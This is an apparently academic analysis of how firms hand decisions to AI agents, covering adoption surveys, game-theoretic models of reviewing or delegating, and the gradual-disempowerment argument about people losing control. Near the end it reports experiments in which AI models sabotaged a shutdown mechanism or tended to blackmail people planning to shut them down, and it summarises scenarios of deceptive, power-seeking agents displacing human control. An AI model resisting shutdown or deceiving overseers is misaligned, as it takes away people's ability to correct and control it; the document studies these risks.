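IBM's respondents run unusually large organizations, so their answers are weak evidence about a typical firm. In the 2026 survey, half of the organizations had annual revenues or budgets above $5.8 billion, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026).

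Official surveys cover a wider range of firms. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) uses two surveys by Denmark's statistical office of private firms with at least five employees. Only 23 percent of the firms contacted in 2023 responded, and 19 percent in 2024, but the researchers could compare respondents with official records on all Danish firms and correct for many of the differences. Respondents averaged about 90 employees, compared with 36 for all firms, and weighting the answers brought the average down to 38.

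Pulito and colleagues looked for firm characteristics that predict adoption instead of relying on managers' explanations. Larger firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to use AI. Employees' education also mattered, but its role varied by technology. However, a firm's size and workforce don't show what it expected its rivals to do.

Reported adoption rates also depend heavily on which firms are surveyed and what they are asked. Pulito and colleagues cite official European figures showing that 20 percent of firms used AI in 2025, and a survey of senior executives in four countries that put the share at 69 percent. In IBM's 2025 survey, 61 percent of chief executives said they were actively adopting AI agents and preparing to use them at scale. A small manufacturer that applied this figure to its own competitors could greatly overestimate how many of them are adopting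 agents. The European field experiments found that news about competitors can change firms' plans, so surveys by AI vendors may add to the pressure they report.

### What AI companies say in public

Executives at AI and cloud companies have argued that it is riskier to invest too little than too much. Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors this in July 2024. The following week, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he would rather build computing capacity too early than too late.

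Both were explaining their own spending on infrastructure, and Pichai noted that Alphabet could find other uses for any surplus. A retailer that buys an AI system it doesn't need may have no other use for it. The statements also gave investors the justification they wanted for the expense. In a race where the second firm gains less than the first, a believable promise to keep building might persuade rivals to hold back.

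IBM has made a similar argument to its customers. In the 2025 report, IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders who were not using AI and their own data were deciding "not to compete". In the 2026 edition, he wrote that AI "rewards decisiveness and penalizes hesitation".

Plumb (2026) notes in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then expressed support for greater caution. Amodei's appeal concerned the pace and safety of AI development, not whether other companies should buy AI.

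IBM's advice to customers seems to have changed little after AI share prices fell that autumn. *IBM's AI operating model connects investment and execution* (Gayton, 2026) reports that in December IBM's leaders were explaining how to connect AI spending with measurable business value. IBM's 2025 report had already included a chapter called "Ignore the FOMO, lean into ROI" (return on investment).

### How many firms let agents act alone

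Besides giving advice, an AI agent takes actions for its owner, such as issuing a refund or changing a price. A firm that buys one can still require an employee to approve every action.

TCS (2026), an Indian technology services company, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries at organizations with annual revenues of at least $500 million. It found that 10 percent of enterprises let agents carry out decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas". The press release headline omitted that qualification, stating that just 10 percent let AI act without human oversight. The 10 percent would exclude a company whose agents act alone in a single department, so the share that allows some independent action may be much larger.

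The technology publication VentureBeat's August 2026 survey asked more narrowly about changes to "production", the live systems that a company and its customers rely on. Plumb reports that 56 percent of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents either allowed some of these changes without human review, if they passed automated checks, or were building systems to allow this within a year. The figure was 75 percent in July.

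The August figure combines the 32 percent of companies that already allowed such changes for specific low-risk agents or tasks with the 24 percent that were working toward allowing them. The combined figure could therefore fall because companies dropped their plans, even if none restored human review. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

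The sample was also small. Of the 140 people who responded in August, about 118 worked at organizations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and these respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. The July survey used a separate group. More respondents had the final say over AI purchases in August than in July, but this doesn't explain the decline, because the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88 to 61 percent.

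Plumb says the data don't establish why companies became more cautious. Unreliable testing is one possible reason. Among respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61 percent said that at least once in the previous year, an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

IBM also surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 48 percent said agents can start and complete tasks across several workflows. This wording does not make clear whether anyone approves the results. Three-quarters of the executives said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI.

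### Why the figures differ so much

EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a survey by the consulting firm EY, and CIO Dive describes one by Kyndryl, a technology services provider. Mills's *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* reports results from Genpact, another services company. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) presents a survey of American retailers, wholesalers and construction firms with revenues of at least $1 billion.

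| What respondents said about their organizations | Share | Number surveyed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have AI agents in production | 79 percent | 2,005 | Mills on Genpact |
| AI has autonomous read and write access to core systems | Two-thirds | 1,100 | CIO Dive on Kyndryl |
| Agents can start and complete tasks across workflows | 48 percent | 1,667 | EconoTimes on IBM |
| Agents can make or approve material business decisions | 41 percent | 1,754 | EconoTimes on EY |
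| Some low-risk changes to live systems need no human review | 32 percent of those with autonomous agents | 140 | Plumb on VentureBeat |
| Agents carry out decisions without approval in multiple areas | 10 percent | 1,333 | TCS |
| AI has full freedom to act | None | 60 | PYMNTS |

The same company could count as autonomous in one survey and not in another. Suppose an online retailer has an agent that finds broken pages on its website, repairs them and publishes the repairs if they pass automated tests. A second agent recommends prices, but a manager approves each one. The retailer has agents in production and lets one change a live system without review, so it would count toward the 79 and 32 percent figures. It wouldn't count toward the 10 percent, because it doesn't let agents act alone in multiple business areas, and probably not toward the 41 percent, because few people would call repairing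 a web page a material business decision.

Some figures count decisions instead of companies. In IBM's 2026 survey, chief executives said that AI makes 25 percent of operational decisions without human intervention, in areas such as pricing and inventory. Those decisions may be less important than the ones people make. If a retailer's software changes 9,000 prices a week while its managers make 1,000 other operational decisions, software makes 90 percent of the decisions, even if people still choose every product and supplier. Chief executives also may not know the share accurately, and some may include pricing software that their companies used long before AI agents.

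The same chief executives expected AI to make 48 percent of operational decisions by 2030, but their earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. In 2024, nearly half expected growth to be the main purpose of their investment in advanced AI by 2026, but only 10 percent reported this in 2026. Part of the gap may be because "advanced AI" meant generative AI in the first survey and AI agents in the second.

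### Approval in name only

HFS Research and Genpact surveyed 545 senior executives, and nearly 80 percent said they ran AI agents in assisted or supervised modes, where people keep the authority to approve key decisions.

But requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the decision. In another report, HFS Research found that 53 percent named human involvement as their main way of governing AI, while only 18 percent could question the reasoning behind what they approved. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* describes a survey in which 72 percent of data chiefs would approve agents' critical decisions even if they couldn't review the rationale. If managers routinely approve whatever an agent proposes, the company lets AI decide more than its survey answers suggest.

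Surveys can also overstate how much companies let AI decide, because an agent may rarely use the permission it has. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which more than half said their AI can act on its own. That figure doesn't show how often the AI does so or how much is at stake when it does.

### Sellers' interests and missing questions

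The companies behind these surveys can profit from both high and low figures. A high figure suggests to customers that their competitors are ahead, and a low one that they need help making AI safe to use. For example, the automation company Workato and Amazon's cloud business sponsored a 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which, according to Fortune (2025), only 6 percent fully trusted AI agents with core processes. A sponsor's interest is therefore a reason to check a survey's wording and sample, but we can't tell from it whether a figure is too high or too low.

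The evidence on motives mostly concerns investment, so it does not establish that the same fears lead firms to remove human approval. In the TCS survey, security, risk and governance had more influence than cost or speed on where and how companies used AI. This suggests that many companies were not sacrificing control to move faster, although the question covered AI in general.

A more useful survey would start with firms that have stopped requiring approval for a particular kind of decision. It would ask when they made the change, what they believed at the time about their competitors' approval rules, and whether they would have kept the requirement if they had expected competitors to keep theirs. Researchers could check the dates against the firms' system logs.

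## Models of handing decisions to AI agents

Models of preemption describe a large purchase, such as a printing press or a scanner. Handing decisions to an AI agent may not require a purchase, since a firm may already have the agent and only need to stop checking its work.

### How well AI agents fit a preemption race

In a standard model of an adoption race, the buyer can't recover the price of the technology. Firms usually pay for an AI agent by subscription or per use, so what they can't recover is mostly the cost of connecting it to their systems, testing it and retraining staff. After that, a firm may be able to remove human review at no further cost.

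Falling prices are also a weaker reason to wait when a firm subscribes to an agent instead of buying equipment. A publisher who bought a press early had to keep using an old model, whereas a subscriber benefits from later price cuts and improvements. Delaying a subscription saves only the fees for the months skipped, so a firm can start once the agent is worth more each month than it costs. A firm still has some reason to keep reviewing the agent's decisions until agents make fewer mistakes, especially if one mistake could ruin it.

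Firms in a race must also be able to see each other adopt. Anyone can see a new theater, but a customer who receives a refund can't tell whether an employee or an AI agent approved it. In an experiment reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants who could secretly hand decisions to a language model handed over about 41 percent of them and expected others to do the same. Hila (2026) notes in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that people may also deny using AI or admit to only part of it.

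A firm's conduct can still reveal whether it has handed decisions to an algorithm. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had pairs of participants compete on price and then guess whether their opponent had used an algorithm. When the opponent had handed over all pricing, participants put the chance at 81 percent on average, compared with 38 percent when the opponent had not. When the algorithm only recommended prices, the averages were much closer, at 59 and 46 percent.

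A subscription is easy to cancel, so a rival has little reason to see it as a lasting commitment, and this weakens the race. Reversing delegation is harder once a firm has dismissed the people who made or checked the decisions. The employees who remain may also lose their skills. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models this loss by assuming that skill fades at a constant rate and that people rebuild it only by working without AI or practicing deliberately. In its simulations the rate is 4 percent per period, so a person who did neither would lose a third of their skill in ten periods. After an AI failure, people who must keep up their output may rely on AI even more. These are assumptions, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, delegation is a commitment, which strengthens the race but also gives a cautious firm a reason to wait.

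Finally, firms will race to adopt agents only if there is an advantage to being first. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that the advantage could come from data that agents generate as they work. The firm uses this data to improve its agents and can copy each improvement to all of them. An early user could therefore build a lasting lead, unless its supplier soon sells the same improvements to everyone. But a firm that reviews its agents' decisions also collects data, including its employees' corrections, so the data advantage is a stronger reason to start using agents early than to stop reviewing them early.

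### To review or to let the agent act

Suppose two firms use similar agents, and each must decide whether to review its agent's decisions over the coming year. An agent that acts without review serves customers faster and takes some of them from a slower rival, but it also makes costly mistakes. The table shows one firm's profit, using invented figures.

| | The rival reviews | The rival lets its agent act |
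|---|---|---|
| The firm reviews | 10 | 6 |
| The firm lets its agent act | 9 | 8 |

If the firm is sure that its rival will review, it should review too (10 against 9). If it is sure that its rival will delegate, it should delegate (8 against 6). Let *p* be the chance it puts on the rival delegating:

*expected profit from reviewing = 10 − 4p*

*expected profit from delegating = 9 − p*

Delegating and reviewing have equal expected payoffs when *p*, the chance that the rival delegates, is one-third. A firm that thinks its rival is more likely to review may therefore still delegate, because it earns 2 less by reviewing when its rival delegates but only 1 less by delegating when its rival reviews. If both firms think *p* is above one-third, both delegate, confirming their expectations, and each earns 8 instead of 10.

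Now suppose that a lone delegator earns 12. Delegating is then better whether the rival reviews (12 against 10) or delegates (8 against 6), so the firm delegates whatever it expects its rival to do. Firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* automate for the same reason. Hila assumes this ranking of payoffs for the choice between checking AI output and passing it on unchecked, which makes that choice a prisoner's dilemma. But Hila treats rules about disclosing AI use as a coordination problem, in which people do best to follow the same rule as their colleagues.

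Which case applies depends on whether a firm gains by being the only one to stop reviewing, which Hila's model takes as given. Neither case is a preemption race, because no firm wants to stop first when the profit is 9, and when it is 12 a firm would stop whatever it expected its rival to do.

Better agents could move firms from the first case to the second. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which each decision passes through a chain of people and AI systems that may correct errors or introduce new ones. The best final decision-maker has the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced. If reviewers spoil enough good decisions, even a firm with no rivals benefits from removing them.

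Cancelling the subscription may not undo a bad outcome. When both firms have delegated, a firm that returns to reviewing while its rival keeps delegating sees its annual profit fall from 8 to 6. It can expect to gain by returning only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also return is above two-thirds. If it must also spend 3 to rebuild a review team, it needs three years to recover the money even if it is certain its rival will return, because reviewing would then earn it only 1 a year more than delegating.

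### How quickly a firm finds out

The one-third threshold applies when neither firm can respond during the year. Suppose instead that a firm that starts by reviewing can switch to delegating once it discovers its rival has done so, but a firm that delegates can't go back that year. The threshold then depends on how long it takes to discover the rival's move and copy it.

| Time to discover and copy | Profit from reviewing first, if the rival delegates | Profit from delegating, if the rival reviews first | The firm delegates if it puts the chance of the rival delegating above |
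|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 | 9 | 33 percent |
| Six months | 7 | 8.5 | 60 percent |
| One month | 7.8 | 8.1 | 92 percent |

Both firms can hold back more easily when each can respond quickly to the other, as with joint waiting in the two-firm race. A firm that can respond within a month would delegate at the start only if it were almost certain that its rival would too.

A firm that can't see what its rival is doing is therefore more willing to delegate. An outside audit, or other evidence that the rival still reviews its agent's decisions, could keep both firms reviewing, but only if a firm that delegates alone earns less than 10.

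### Choosing an agent's goals

Owners must also decide what goal to give an agent, and they sometimes do best by choosing one that differs from their own. Economists call this strategic delegation. Hadfield and Koh trace the idea to Schelling (1960), who observed that a person can gain by appointing a negotiator with different incentives, typically one less desperate to reach agreement.

Suppose two firms are dividing a gain of 10 and would normally split it equally. One firm appoints an agent that will walk away with nothing rather than accept less than 7. If the other firm knows this, it does best to accept 3. But if both firms appoint such agents, their demands add up to 14, so there is no deal and neither gets anything.

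In this game, each firm wants to commit before its rival and make sure the rival knows. A firm that knows its rival has appointed a stubborn agent should appoint a flexible one, because it then earns 3 instead of nothing. If the firms can't see each other's choice, a stubborn agent is worthwhile only when the chance that the rival has one too is below 40 percent. Expecting the rival to commit makes a firm hold back here, whereas in the review example it made the firm delegate.

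Fershtman and Judd (1987) applied strategic delegation to companies whose owners hire managers. An owner who cares only about profit may still want to reward a manager partly for sales. Suppose two firms make the same product, and each unit earns a profit of $30 minus $1 for every unit the two firms make in total. If both managers maximize profit, each makes 10 units and earns $100 for the owner.

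Now one owner offers its manager a bonus of $6 for each unit sold and lowers the manager's salary to match, so the bonus costs nothing overall. That manager will make 14 units, and the other manager, knowing this, cuts output to 8. The first owner earns $112 and the second $64. If the second owner offers the same bonus, each firm makes 12 units and earns $72. Each owner does better by offering the bonus whatever the other does, but when both offer it, each earns less than the original $100.

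The bonus works only if the rival knows about it. If the rival kept making 10 units because it hadn't heard of the bonus, the manager would make 13 and the owner would earn $91. When firms compete by setting prices instead, an owner gains from a manager who puts less weight on sales and charges more, because the rival responds by raising its own price.

*Competition, strategic delegation and delay in technology adoption* (Mahathi, Pal and Ramani, 2016), which cites Hoppe's survey, connected this theory to adoption dates. In the two-manager example, suppose a new technology cuts the cost of each unit by $3. Without bonuses, the first firm to adopt earns $44 more. With both bonuses fixed at $6, it earns only $40 more, so it would wait longer for the price of the technology to fall. If the owners can reset the bonuses after the adoption, the gain is almost $50 and the firm would adopt sooner.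 Strategic delegation can therefore delay adoption or bring it forward, depending on how easily owners can change their instructions.

Owners who hire human managers can choose only from the people available and the incentives those people respond to. Hadfield and Koh point out that owners could in principle give an AI agent almost any preferences. In their game, owners first choose their agents' preferences, and the agents then bargain over a gain. They warn that the freedom to choose preferences could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gain, as when both firms in the bargaining example demanded 7.

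The same flexibility can weaken the commitment. An owner who can instruct an agent to refuse anything below 7 can also change that instruction later, and a rival that knows this may hold out. The agent also may not have the preferences its owner chose. Hadfield and Koh cite research that challenges the idea that language models have stable, steerable preferences, and they stress that developers can't be sure what goals training has produced.

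Commitments would be easier to verify if agents could read each other's source code. Hadfield and Koh discuss work by Tennenholtz (2004), who showed that such programs can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In the review example with a lone-delegator profit of 12, each firm could run a program that sends decisions to an employee only if the rival's program contains the same rule. A firm that removed the rule would lose its rival's cooperation and earn 8 instead of 10, so neither would want to remove it. This would work only if the firms ran the code they showed each other and the employees examined the decisions properly.

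### A penalty for falling below average

Competition can also push people toward AI by changing the standard that others judge them against. In Meng's model, people choose what share of their demanding work to hand to AI. AI raises their output now but erodes their skills and leaves them with work they can't check or correct themselves. A person whose output falls below the average pays a penalty, which stands for lower wages or the risk of losing a job:

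*payoff = output − penalty rate × shortfall below the average*

Meng concludes that people use more AI than is best for them collectively, partly because each person's use raises the average that everyone else must meet. Meng calls this an arms race and proposes a tax on AI use to correct it.

But the penalty for falling below average does not cause the excess AI use in Meng's model. When everyone makes the same choice, nobody falls below average or incurs the penalty, and Meng's conditions for how much AI each person uses are the same as they would be without it. The excess arises because heavy reliance on the same AI systems makes widespread failures more likely, and because society loses people who can catch errors. Each person ignores most of both harms, whatever they expect others to do.

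The penalty could still make expectations matter. Suppose the benefit of handing over slightly more work is 10 × (1 − the share already handed over), and the future cost is 10 × that share. Without a penalty, people hand over half of their work. Suppose instead that people lose an extra half unit for each unit their output falls below the average. Someone below the average then gains one and a half times as much from using more AI, and would hand over up to 60 percent of their work. Any share from 50 to 60 percent is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. If people expect everyone else to hand over 60 percent, they do the same to avoid falling behind, even though all of them would be better off at 50 percent.

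### People who let programs play for them

In several experiments, people cooperated better when a program acted for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put participants in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, participants could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 units, they kept whatever they had left. If not, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it all.

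When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person instead chose one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did. When participants set the program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 groups did. These are too few groups to rule out chance, but a plausible reason for the difference is that participants could not change a program during the game, so they couldn't stop contributing out of anger or suspicion. Most of them still said they would rather play for themselves next time.

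A larger experiment had a less favorable result. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 460 people in groups of four. Each group needed to raise 80 units and faced a 50 percent risk of loss if it fell short. People who programmed an agent contributed in more rounds than those who played directly. But when players could choose among five amounts instead of three, 91 percent of the groups playing directly succeeded, significantly more than the groups using agents. The programs were imprecise and wasted money. With three amounts, groups using agents overshot the target by about 12 units on average in the first game.

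Both experiments required some people to delegate. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people could choose at each turn whether to use a language model. They traded colored chips in groups of three. The model offered advice in one game, commented on their proposals in another and could act for them in a third. Groups gained significantly more from trade only when the model could act for them. In the other two games, people often changed or ignored its better suggestions. Yet 44 percent preferred the adviser, and only 19 percent preferred the model that could act for them.

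Delegation in this game also helped the other players. The model proposed better trades, which raised the gains of people who weren't using it by 21.6 percent. In the review example, a firm's delegation cut its rival's profit from 10 to 6, and that loss made the rival want to follow. Everyone could gain from a deal in the trading game, whereas firms competing for the same customers may have much less to share.

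Delegation can also make bad conduct easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. People requested cheating more often when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe mixed findings, including people who bargained more fairly through a program and people who exploited cooperative machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also concludes that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation.

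The pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues most closely resembles a firm's decision about whether to delegate. They assigned 100 people to set prices themselves, 100 to a group that could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and 100 to a group that only received price recommendations from the algorithm. Everyone played five games. The algorithm charged the price that maximized joint profit, cut its price if the rival undercut it, and returned to the high price once both had charged the low one. Average profits per round were as follows:

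| | Full delegation | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 120 each | 68.7 each |
| Only one uses it | User 57.5, other 95.2 | User 60.8, other 61.5 |
| Neither uses it | 50.3 each | 70.0 each |

When players delegated fully to the algorithm, using it was a dominant strategy because it earned them more on average whatever the opponent did. When the algorithm only made recommendations, which players could override, they did better by matching the opponent's choice, so using it paid only for a player who put the chance of the opponent using it above about 56 percent. That figure is uncertain because few pairs played without the algorithm.

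Participants were about 29 percentage points more likely to use the algorithm when they could override it, but its use declined over the five games whether or not they could. With full delegation, a player who used the algorithm earned much less than an opponent who did not. In about a third of these mixed pairs, the opponent repeatedly undercut the algorithm, even though cooperating with it would have earned them more. Normann and colleagues think these opponents wanted to beat the other person. Players who had delegated earned only 21 a round against them, compared with 90 against other opponents, which probably discouraged those players from delegating again.

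These players had little reason to delegate first, since the one who held back did better. The experiment recorded beliefs about opponents only after each game and did not vary them, so it can't show whether expecting an opponent to delegate makes people delegate. Researchers could test this by telling some players, before they choose, how often their next opponent delegated in earlier games.

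## The argument that anticipation alone could cost people control

In the earlier example, two firms that both stopped reviewing their agents' decisions each lost a fifth of their profit. Several writers on AI risk describe a much larger loss. If enough owners hand decisions to AI agents, people could end up with little influence over the economy and government, even if no agent ever disobeys. Most of these writers expect competition to eliminate firms that don't delegate. But people could lose influence sooner if owners delegate because they expect each other to.

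### Five premises

1. Each AI agent does what its owner wants.
2. A firm that lets agents decide gains an advantage over rivals that keep people in charge.
3. Owners expect their rivals to delegate, and they delegate for that reason.
4. Delegation is hard to undo.
5. Together, the delegated decisions leave people with little influence over the institutions they depend on.

If all five are true, people could lose control without an AI rebellion and without a single cautious firm closing.

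Owners can lose control of a market even when their agents obey them. Suppose a bank tells its agent to lend quickly and safely, and the agent gives better terms to companies that answer its questions within seconds. A retailer's agent prefers suppliers that can confirm an order immediately. A supplier whose managers approve every deal now pays more for credit and loses orders, so it hands those decisions to an agent too. The result is a market in which people are too slow to take part, which no owner chose and no owner can change alone.

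### Where the premises come from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) provides most of the argument. Governments and companies serve people partly because people can vote and can shop elsewhere, and partly because they need people as workers and taxpayers. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even while each AI system pursues the goals it was given, because competition pushes decision-makers to hand authority to AI and displaces those who resist.

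In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells a story about software that can do a manager's job. Companies that don't use it begin to fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other because they can close deals faster, and eventually people depend on them too much to shut them down. To show that the outcome doesn't depend on who moves first, Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up.

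Hendrycks (2023) applies evolutionary reasoning in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In his scenario, people check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without needing to correct it, they drop the checks to save effort. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't, and AI agents that deceive people and seek power spread most widely.

| Premise | Kulveit and colleagues | Critch | Hendrycks |
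|---|---|---|---|
| Agents obey their owners | Yes | No, their real objectives are opaque | No, selfish agents spread |
| Delegation gives an advantage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owners delegate because they expect rivals to | Only a related idea | Not stated | Not stated |
| Delegation is hard to undo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People lose influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The premise about expectations is therefore an addition to all three. The related idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* is "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they invest less in the human skills that work requires, which makes human workers easier to replace. But this expectation is about what AI will be able to do, and a firm could hold it without thinking about its rivals.

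The more recent *Adopt or Be Undercut* (Ziekenoppasser-Powell, 2026) combines pressure with selection. It starts from company directors' duty to run their firms efficiently. When other firms use AI to cut costs, it argues, they lower the costs a firm must reach to count as efficient, so directors have to adopt AI too. Competition then drives firms without AI out of the market. A board might act on this duty before it has lost a customer, but it would still be reacting to what other firms have already done. The paper illustrates its argument with cases from the courts, content distribution and knowledge services, but these don't test whether boards reason this way.

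People might also lose control without any competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats a person's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever the agent's goal. It argues that even a single agent constrained to protect people's welfare could rationally leave them with only nominal authority. If so, slowing a race between owners would not be enough to keep people in charge.

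### Why surviving firms are no reassurance

If selection drives the change, firms that keep human approval lose customers and some of them close, which warns anyone who values human control that firms are losing business by keeping it. If anticipation drives the change, there may be no such warning, because cautious firms give up human approval early and stay in business.

Anticipation can also spread delegation much faster than market growth alone. Suppose 10 percent of an industry's business goes to firms that let agents decide. If those firms grow by 20 percent a year and the others shrink by 5 percent, the delegating firms will take a little over nine years to reach half of the industry. If the other firms foresee this, they may all switch at their next annual budget.

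Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can deal with a gradual loss of influence as it emerges because, unlike a sudden AI takeover, it would give them time to understand the problem, with powerful AI to help. That is a reasonable hope if the change takes nine years, but less so if most firms switch within one.

The absence of failures among cautious firms isn't evidence for the argument either. These firms may survive because human approval costs them very little, in which case they have no reason to abandon it.

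### Three signs that would separate anticipation from selection

The simplest sign of anticipation is timing. If firms hand over decisions before any cautious competitor has closed, exit can't be the cause. Researchers should also check that the firms hadn't already lost business, since a firm that delegates after a bad year is reacting to a loss.

Firms that anticipate their rivals should also respond when their beliefs about those rivals are corrected. Suppose an industry body audits a random sample of firms and finds that most still review their agents' decisions. A firm that planned to stop reviewing because it expected others to stop should reconsider when it hears this, even if its opinion of the agents stays the same.

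Finally, delegation should reverse when the expected rivals do not appear. A firm that removed approval steps to match a competitor's agent should restore human approval if the competitor cancels its plans.

These signs can also help distinguish anticipation from the possibility that delegation pays regardless of what rivals do.

| What researchers would look for | Selection | Anticipation | Delegation pays regardless |
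|---|---|---|---|
| Firms delegate before cautious firms lose business | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Firms change their plans on learning that rivals are holding back | No | Yes | No |
| Firms restore human approval when rivals don't delegate | No | Yes, if they still can | No |

Reversals are the hardest sign to use, because the argument depends on delegation being hard to undo. A firm that has dismissed its reviewers may regret the decision and still not reverse it. Researchers would do better to look for reversals while firms are still planning to delegate or running trials.

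Earlier studies found some of these signs, though in decisions that did not involve removing human approval. The American cable companies upgraded before they had lost customers to a city system, and European firms that had overestimated their competitors' AI investment cut their own plans when they learned the true figures.

### How well the premises hold up

Current AI agents do not always obey. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Disobedience doesn't refute the argument, because it would probably make it harder for people to keep control. The point of assuming obedience is to ask whether making AI obedient would be enough for people to keep control.

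Davidson thinks it largely would be, and that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI that does not serve people's interests or end with a few people holding most of the power. Kulveit disagreed in the comments on Davidson's post, partly because they differ on whom the AI would obey. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, which may not be the same as serving the officials nominally in charge. A company's agent could likewise protect the company's market share even when the company's owner would rather give some up to stay in control.

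Delegation gives an advantage in some markets but not in others. Slower trading firms miss profitable trades, and hospitals without surgical robots lost patients to other hospitals. But in Brown and MacKay's model, the slower of two online stores earned more after its rival automated, and in the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, players who delegated fully did worse than opponents who didn't.

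Owners have a reason to form expectations about each other because, as Hadfield and Koh note, an agent's value to one buyer depends on the agents other buyers have. There is less evidence that such expectations have led firms to delegate. The European experiments show only that beliefs about competitors can change investment plans. No experiment has changed what owners believe about rivals' approval rules and then recorded whether they dropped their own.

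How hard it is to undo delegation depends on what else has changed. Hila draws on Brian Arthur's work on lock-in, which showed that a product everybody already uses can be the better choice even when a superior one exists. In the bank example, a supplier that restored human approval would face the same problem, because its bank and customers now expect instant answers. But Hila says these habits are stable only within limits, because users who find too many errors lose trust and change their behavior. The players in the pricing experiment used the algorithm less with each game.

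Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making. A company could switch off its AI purchasing agent for a week, for example, and see whether its staff can still do the buying. Such tests would show how hard delegation is to undo and help keep it reversible by forcing companies to retain people with the necessary skills. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest tracking how many people remain in the groups that make important decisions, because no single change is likely to look catastrophic.

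The final premise, that people end up with little influence, is the furthest from anything researchers have measured. Surveys that count automated decisions don't show who could still change the rules behind them. Davidson adds that people would still own companies and other assets after AI replaced their labor, so the income would still go to human owners, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. Kulveit replies that ownership and taxes depend on the state continuing to enforce them in people's interest, and that people may have little say over income collected in their name.

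Part of this disagreement is about which people would lose control. Davidson accepts that most people could lose economic and political power, but doubts that the few who control the leading companies and states would lose theirs. The argument therefore gives better support for the claim that most people could lose control than for the claim that everyone will.

### Whether owners would count the cost

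Davidson asks why a few dozen powerful people would compete so hard that they themselves lost control, especially if truthful AI assistants could warn them. An owner who values control should count losing it as a disadvantage of delegating, just as they would count an agent's mistakes.

An owner who cares about people losing control may still delegate if they think control is already lost. Suppose ten large firms each gain 2 by delegating, and people lose control if six or more do, which each owner counts as a loss of 50. An owner who expects exactly five others to delegate will hold back, because a sixth would cause the loss of control. But an owner who expects all nine others to delegate will delegate too, since holding back would forgo the gain of 2 without preventing the loss. If all ten expect this, each ends up 48 worse off than if none had delegated. With different expectations, five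 could delegate while the other five held back, and people would remain in control.

The damage might instead grow a little with each firm that delegates, while each owner bears only a share of it, as in the layoff trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas distinguish that trap from a coordination failure that communication could resolve. If loss of control works the same way, owners who foresee it may still delegate, but their expectations about each other no longer matter.

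Davidson's objection is strongest when the outcome depends on only a few owners. Each then bears a larger share of any gradual damage and is more likely to be the one whose choice decides the outcome. The argument about anticipation is more plausible for thousands of ordinary companies, none of which can preserve human influence by itself.

### Waiting and keeping agreements

Foresight can lead firms to wait as well as race. Two firms may both put off adoption if each knows that the other would quickly follow an early move. Davidson expects leaders to face one another repeatedly, so each would have reason to cooperate now to avoid retaliation later. Hila similarly argues that communication and institutional rules can keep people who use AI at work from all settling into unchecked delegation.

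But rivals can punish delegation only if they detect it, which is hard to do from outside. Even owners who would all gain from an agreement may disagree about how to divide the gain, including who must give up the most profitable uses of AI. After setting out these objections, Davidson also tries to make the best case for the other side, in which the people who would have to agree include hundreds of executives, officials and company owners, some of whom refuse to deal with each other because of past conflicts.

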